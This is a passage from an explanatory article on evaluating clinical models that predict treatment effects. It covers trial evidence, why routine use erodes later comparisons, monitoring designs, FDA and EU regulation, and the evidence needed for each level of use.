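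The algorithm predicts prognosis, not which therapy would help more, and the results give little evidence that it matched patients to the right therapy. The stratified group's advantage over the stepped group was clear among patients with a good predicted outcome (58.3% against 48.3%) but not among those with a poor one (39.4% against 33.8%), whom the researchers had expected to benefit most. Longer therapy was given to 56.9% of the stratified group, compared with 29.1% of the stepped group. Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge that this greater use of longer therapy, rather than better matching, may explain the result. A fairer comparison would offer longer therapy to as many patients, chosen by a simple rule. Selection may also have affected the result, because clinicians knew their assigned group when they recruited patients, and the stratified group contained more complex cases.

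The PReDicT trial tested an algorithm that used mood questionnaires and a test of how patients read facial expressions to predict, after a week or two on an antidepressant, whether the drug would work. The trial randomised 913 patients in five European countries to algorithm-guided treatment or usual care (Browning, Bilderbeck and colleagues, 2021, *The clinical effectiveness of using a predictive algorithm to guide antidepressant treatment*). Depression responded to treatment in 55.9% of the guided group and 51.8% of the usual-care group (odds ratio 1.18, 0.89 to 1.56). Anxiety at eight weeks and everyday functioning at 24 weeks improved more with guidance, but these were secondary outcomes in an unblinded trial.

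Doctors acted on the predictions, changing the medication of 65% of the patients who were predicted not to respond. But in earlier work the algorithm had been only 60% accurate, and a correct forecast that one drug will fail doesn't show that a higher dose or another drug will succeed. The investigators had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. Reliably detecting the observed difference of 4 points would take about 2,450 patients per arm.

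Another mistake is to treat every result from a randomised trial as a randomised comparison. Lutz, Deisenhofer and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective evaluation of a clinical decision support system in psychological therapy*, randomised 538 pairs of therapists and patients at a psychotherapy clinic to have access to a decision-support system or not. Patients did better, by about 0.3 standard deviations, when therapists followed the recommended strategy in the first ten sessions. The system's feedback on progress had no overall effect. The 0.3 difference is an observational result, because the trial randomised access to the system, not whether therapists followed its advice. Therapists may have followed it more often with patients who were easier to treat.

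None of these trials measured the separate benefit of a validated treatment-effect prediction. But they show that doctors will use such tools, and that a tool can improve care for reasons unrelated to its model's accuracy.

### Why routine use makes later checks harder

Once doctors follow a model's advice on whom to treat, they lose the comparison between similar treated and untreated patients that every earlier check relied on. Suppose a hospital gives the drug to everyone in the high group of the invented trial. At first, the drug lowers their risk of death from 20% to 15%. Some years later, better nursing has lowered the risk without the drug to 15%, so the drug no longer helps. The hospital still sees 15% of these patients die, as the model predicts for treated patients. It can't detect the change because it has no untreated patients to compare them with.

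Patients whose doctors override the model's advice can't serve as a comparison group for patients whose doctors follow it, because unrecorded reasons for the override, such as frailty, would confound the comparison. Retraining the model on these records would build that bias into the next version.

Routine monitoring is still worthwhile. A hospital can track missing inputs, changes in laboratory methods, the share of patients advised to have treatment, the rate of overrides, and predicted against observed outcomes under the treatment given. A sudden change in any of these should prompt an investigation, but steady figures don't prove that the predicted effects remain correct. That requires a comparison between treatments, which a hospital can preserve in several ways:

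- **Randomise patients for whom the model gives no advice.** Neither choice is clearly better for them, but the results don't directly test the clear recommendations.
- **Introduce the model at different hospitals in random order.** Hospitals still waiting provide a comparison with usual care, but only until the last one adopts the model.
- **Compare patients just above and just below the threshold.** People with predicted gains of 5.1 and 4.9 points are alike but receive different advice. This estimates the effect only near the threshold, and it needs many patients.
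- **Keep randomising a small share of everyone.** This gives the most complete check, at a price.

Continuing to randomise patients can cause avoidable deaths. Suppose a network of hospitals treats 10,000 patients like those in the high group each year and randomises 1,000 of them, half to the drug and half to no drug. After a year, the estimated effect has a standard error of 2.4 points, too large to confirm a 5-point benefit reliably. If that benefit is real, about 25 of the 500 patients assigned to no drug will have died because they didn't receive it. Few ethics committees would accept this when the outcome is death. The same design could be reasonable for comparing two established blood-sugar drugs.

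### What US and EU rules require

In the United States, some treatment-effect models need no regulatory review at all. A 2016 law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets in non-binding guidance dated 29 January:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as heart tracings and genetic sequences.
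2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, diagnoses and single test results.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A model that reads biopsy images fails the first criterion. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth, because doctors have no time to review its reasoning. Software that advises patients directly is also a device. The third criterion allows a ranked list of treatments but not a single specific instruction. However, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA says it doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the agency hasn't defined "clinically appropriate" or changed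 its reading of the law, so such software depends on the FDA's choice not to enforce the requirements.

The guidance recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing their data and validation results in plain language, including sub-populations in which performance is untested or highly variable. These descriptions would help a reviewer, but the guidance doesn't set a minimum standard for the accuracy of predicted effects. A blood pressure model with routine inputs could probably qualify as non-device software without passing an external test, so a hospital shouldn't treat exemption as evidence that a model works.

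The European Union regulates more of this software. Under Rule 11 of its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is in at least class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent body must assess such software before it goes on the market, and the manufacturer must supply clinical evidence and monitor performance afterwards. Under the 2024 AI Act, AI systems that need this assessment are high-risk and must also meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. As adopted, the Act applies those requirements to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and a month later it proposed changes to the device rules, so a hospital should check the consolidated texts before signing a contract.

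### Matching the evidence to the use

The evidence a model needs depends on how much control over treatment it will have.

| Use | Minimum evidence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | A clear claim and data that could support it | The predictions don't reach anyone treating the patients |
| Choosing patients for a trial | Sorted-group effects in the predicted order in held-out randomised patients, after an honest account of every model tried | Chance still decides the treatment, and the trial includes some patients whom the model would leave out |
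| Advice to a clinician | A frozen model that passes an external randomised test at the decision threshold, with higher net benefit than treating everyone, treating nobody and the current rule | The doctor sees the interval and any untested groups, and the model gives no advice when the interval includes the threshold |
| Default treatment | A randomised trial in which model-guided care improves outcomes over the best simple policy, with support from a second setting | Doctors can override the default and record why, and some form of randomised comparison continues |

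A model should be used only up to the highest level for which it meets every requirement, and that level should be judged separately for each decision and group of patients. For example, a model might advise doctors about adults under 80 but remain a research tool for older patients.

These boundaries can shift depending on how much harm a useless model would do. Suppose a drug saves eight lives per 100 patients on average, and a useless model recommends withholding it from a random 30%. If doctors follow the model, 24 more patients per 1,000 will die than if everyone were treated. If two treatments instead work equally well on average and have similar side effects and costs, using a useless model to choose between them wastes effort but does no harm on average. A hospital could reasonably accept weaker evidence for advice in the second case, provided that patients can still choose.

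If developers retrain the model, add a laboratory test as an input or change the threshold, the hospital should limit the new version to uses supported by evidence on that version, even if it used the earlier version more widely.
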